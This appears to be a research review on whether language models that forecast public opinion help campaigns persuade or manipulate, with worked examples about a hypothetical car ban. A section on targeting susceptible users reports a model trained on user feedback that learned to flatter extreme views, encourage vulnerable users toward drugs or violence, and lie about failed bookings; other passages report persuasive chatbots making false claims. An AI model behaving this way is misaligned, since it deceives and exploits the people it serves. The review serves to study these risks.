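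Telling users how opinion divides would inform them more than a refusal, but the percentages could also be sycophantic. Choi and colleagues found that telling a model which side it had taken could shift its estimate of public support, and a user's opinion might have a similar effect. Researchers could test this with the standard experiment, asking for the percentages and varying only the user. If a model told supporters of the car ban that 60% of residents supported it, but told opponents that only 45% did, this would be as sycophantic as open flattery and harder for either user to notice.

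## Whether predicting opinion helps to manipulate it

A manipulative model changes the user's opinion to suit somebody else, for example by deceiving the user or exploiting a weakness, whereas a sycophantic model adapts its answer to the user. Forecasts of opinion could help with manipulation. Suppose a group that opposes the car ban has a model write 1,000 messages and predict how shopkeepers, parents and commuters would react to each one. The group then sends each audience the message predicted to get the best reaction, and a chatbot argues with anyone who replies.

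Using a model's predictions to manipulate opinion works only if the model can predict which messages are more persuasive, and tailoring helps only if different audiences respond best to different messages. People also have to pay attention to the messages, and the change in their opinion has to last or affect what they do. Most of the evidence comes from persuasion experiments, which measure how far opinions move. An honest argument can also move opinions, so a large effect isn't in itself evidence of manipulation.

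### Forecasting which messages work

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask them all the same question. The effect of a message is the difference between its readers' average answer and that of a comparison group. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans in each group would answer, and compared the simulated answers to forecast each effect. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

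A later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, revised the archive to 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's training data may have included some of the results, but the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted when that data ended. It also remained high for openly available models, which people can run without a company's safeguards.

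The forecasts systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an Australian researcher who discussed the study when it came out. This bias is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know how much a message matters, but much less serious for a campaign that only wants to find the most effective message. Suppose supporters of the car ban test three messages.

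| | Actual support | Forecast support | Actual effect (points) | Forecast effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 52% | 62% | – | – |
| Cleaner air | 56% | 70% | +4 | +8 |
| Safer streets | 54% | 66% | +2 | +4 |
| Quieter evenings | 53% | 64% | +1 | +2 |

The forecast picks the right message even though its shares are wrong by 10 to 14 points, which would be too inaccurate for an opinion poll. The 10-point error in the starting level cancels when the campaign subtracts one condition from another, and doubling every effect doesn't change their order. The ranking would change only if the forecast exaggerated or understated some messages' effects more than others.

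The correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well a model would rank messages for one campaign. The 70 experiments covered different subjects, and a model could score well partly by recognising which experiments had strong effects overall. The *Nature* version also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many ways of achieving the same goal and so are closer to a campaign's choice between messages. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

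### How much the choice adds

Even a mediocre ranking can be useful. If the forecasts and the real effects both roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the message with the best forecast instead of a random one adds about

$$G\approx r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between forecast and real effects, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real effects, and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 messages, $m_n$ is 1.87. If the messages' effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a correlation of 0.85 adds 1.6 points and a correlation of 0.40 adds 0.7. With a correlation of 0.40, testing 1,000 messages instead of 20 raises the gain only to 1.3 points. When all the messages work about equally well, $\sigma$ is small, so even a perfect forecaster adds little.

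Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection on real people. In their three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the forecasting model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

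This selection added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. It raised the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which would leave the forecaster less to choose from. The study compared only replies to the same instructions, so a campaign that compared different strategies might gain more.

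The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model with safeguards that make it refuse to write anti-vaccine messages could still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection.

### Whether tailoring adds much

Suppose a message about cleaner air moves parents by 4 points and shopkeepers by 2, while a message about new customers moves each group by 3. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone either message moves them by an average of 3 points. Sending each group the message that moves it more raises the average to 3.5, so tailoring adds half a point even with perfect forecasts. If the same message worked best for both groups, tailoring would add nothing.

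Forecasting these differences is also harder than forecasting an average effect. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A tailored message relies on an interaction between message and audience, but many interactions in psychology don't involve audiences, so this evidence is indirect. According to Bickley, GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, though some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples.

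Hackenburg and colleagues directly measured the value of tailoring. Some models received the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and some were also trained on demographic and political details. The table compares the effect of tailoring with the effects of other changes in the same set of experiments. The changes applied to different models, so small differences between rows mean little.

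| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.43 |
| Forecaster picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Forecaster picks the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the experiments. The comparison may understate what a model gains from knowing a person's views, because a chatbot without a profile can still learn about someone from the conversation. A model writing an advertisement can't learn about the reader this way. Even so, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that GPT-4 messages using up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than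 a good generic message.

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Compared with a human opponent who lacked this information, GPT-4 with the information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. GPT-4 without it raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be due to chance.

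The 81.2% figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the effect of personalisation. The effect of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but their *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, reports an increase in odds of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). This result is consistent with either a large benefit or none, so the much larger samples of Hackenburg and colleagues deserve more weight.

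However, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, from demographic labels to personality traits. A better method might help more than those tested so far, but the existing evidence doesn't support the assumption that information about a person is enough to make a model far more persuasive.

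### Large amounts of information

Newer experiments suggest that AI persuades well mainly because it can supply so much information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. The models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

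The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Short replies also leave less room for tailoring, so this experiment alone doesn't show which part of the longer replies mattered. But in the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that every model it tested was more persuasive than the human comparison on immigration.

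Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, a checking model rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. However, the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. Llama 3.1 405B made more inaccurate claims when told to use fabricated information, but it was no more persuasive. A campaign that maximises persuasion could therefore mislead people without intending to, and a good forecaster of their reactions would not correct this.

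A model that is good at changing opinions may also be a poor guide to changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested 14,779 people and found that conversations with AI could lead them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, so a campaign that used forecasts of opinion to pick its message might pick the wrong one for getting people to act. All eight strategies the study aimed at behaviour beat the strategy that changed attitudes most. The eight differed little from one another, so forecasting which of them would work best would have helped little.

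### Learning to target susceptible users

The opponents of the car ban set out to influence people, but a model could learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, to win a thumbs-up from simulated users. On political questions, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. This is a severe form of the sycophancy discussed in the previous section.

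In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence. Only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The backgrounds implied that the susceptible users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result did not require telling the model this. Nobody asked the model to forecast reactions, but training strengthened the replies that each kind of user rewarded, which had the same effect as targeting.

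Average scores can hide such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking.

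The users were simulated, and real people might not reward such replies or reveal their susceptibility so clearly. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. Later experiments with o3 by Højmark and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to act on its beliefs about what a grader wants. Hackenburg and colleagues, also in later work, trained their forecaster on real people's changes of opinion, and its selections made the open models' claims slightly less accurate. Neither of these later studies tested whether a model treats susceptible people differently, which is the part of the 2024 result that most needs a test with real users.

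### What campaigns do and what people fear they will do

Reaching people is harder outside an experiment. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study were paid crowd workers, who talked to the model for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges. The researchers doubt that many people would voluntarily have such long political discussions. If a conversation raises support by 10 points but only 2% of voters have one, overall support rises by 0.2 points. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which would leave about 0.08 points. That could still decide an extremely close vote, unless the other side did the same.

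Political actors have already used AI to deliver messages. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) classified reported cases of misuse and found a handful in which political actors used AI for highly targeted outreach. Some cloned their own voices to address constituents in their native languages, and others used AI callers to hold tailored conversations with voters. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations. These reports don't show how many opinions were changed as a result.

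Aaru, the vendor mentioned earlier, sells a product called Dynamo that simulates voters from census data to forecast US elections. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) notes that little information is available about Dynamo's methods or validation. A campaign could go a short step beyond forecasting by showing the simulated voters a message before asking how they would vote.

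Researchers have warned that that step could be used for manipulation, but they have not yet documented anyone doing so. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) names two possible misuses of simulated publics: testing manipulative messages at scale and presenting synthetic opinion as real. It gives no example of a campaign testing messages this way. That isn't strong evidence that campaigns don't do it, since they can test messages on a model privately and have no reason to publish the results.

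Publishing synthetic opinion is easier to observe. Axios, for example, reported Aaru's simulated result about doctors and nurses as a finding about people. That case was probably harmless, but a false figure on a contested question might not be. If a synthetic poll put support for the car ban at 60% when it was really 52%, some undecided people might join the apparent majority. But some supporters might not vote, thinking they had already won, so the net effect is hard to predict.

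*Mapping Compliance* (2025), a classification of political content for use with the EU's election rules, includes fictitious or false polls that aim to mobilise or discourage voters, but it doesn't measure whether they work. A more accurate forecaster ranks messages more reliably in message testing, but its published figures also mislead people less. Someone who wants to deceive the public can invent the figures without using a forecaster.

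### Using forecasts to understand opponents

Better forecasts could also correct people's mistakes about those who disagree with them. In Meister and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 estimated groups' answers more accurately than crowd workers did, which gives this idea some support. A supporter of the car ban could ask a model how many drivers also support it, and might learn that the two sides are closer than they seem.

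A forecast can help a campaign choose a message if it ranks the messages correctly, but understanding opponents requires accurate estimates of how many of them hold each view. If 40% of drivers support the ban and a model predicts 10%, drivers will look almost unanimously opposed, though the model might still identify the message that would move them most. Models often exaggerate the differences between groups, so a forecast could make opponents seem more extreme than they are and still be useful to a campaign.

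There is better evidence that individual tailoring can help people reach accurate beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 talked with participants about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. The conversations reduced belief by about 21%, and the effect was still present two months later. This shows that the same techniques can be used to correct beliefs as well as to deceive. But the experiment used what people said they believed to change their minds, so it doesn't show that forecasts help people understand one another.

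Health agencies could also use forecasts to choose which vaccination messages to test on people. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, which supports using the model to narrow the choice before a real experiment. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) considers using models to match voters to parties, which would serve the voters themselves. It proposes judging the advice by whether voters who followed it would end up with parties closer to their own views, and by whether it agrees with a conventional matching program.

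A similar test could show whether forecasts improve understanding. Researchers would ask people to estimate the other side's opinions, show some of them a model's stated distribution, and ask again. They would then compare both sets of estimates with a new survey, and check separately whether people had become more accurate about how much members of the other side disagree with each other.
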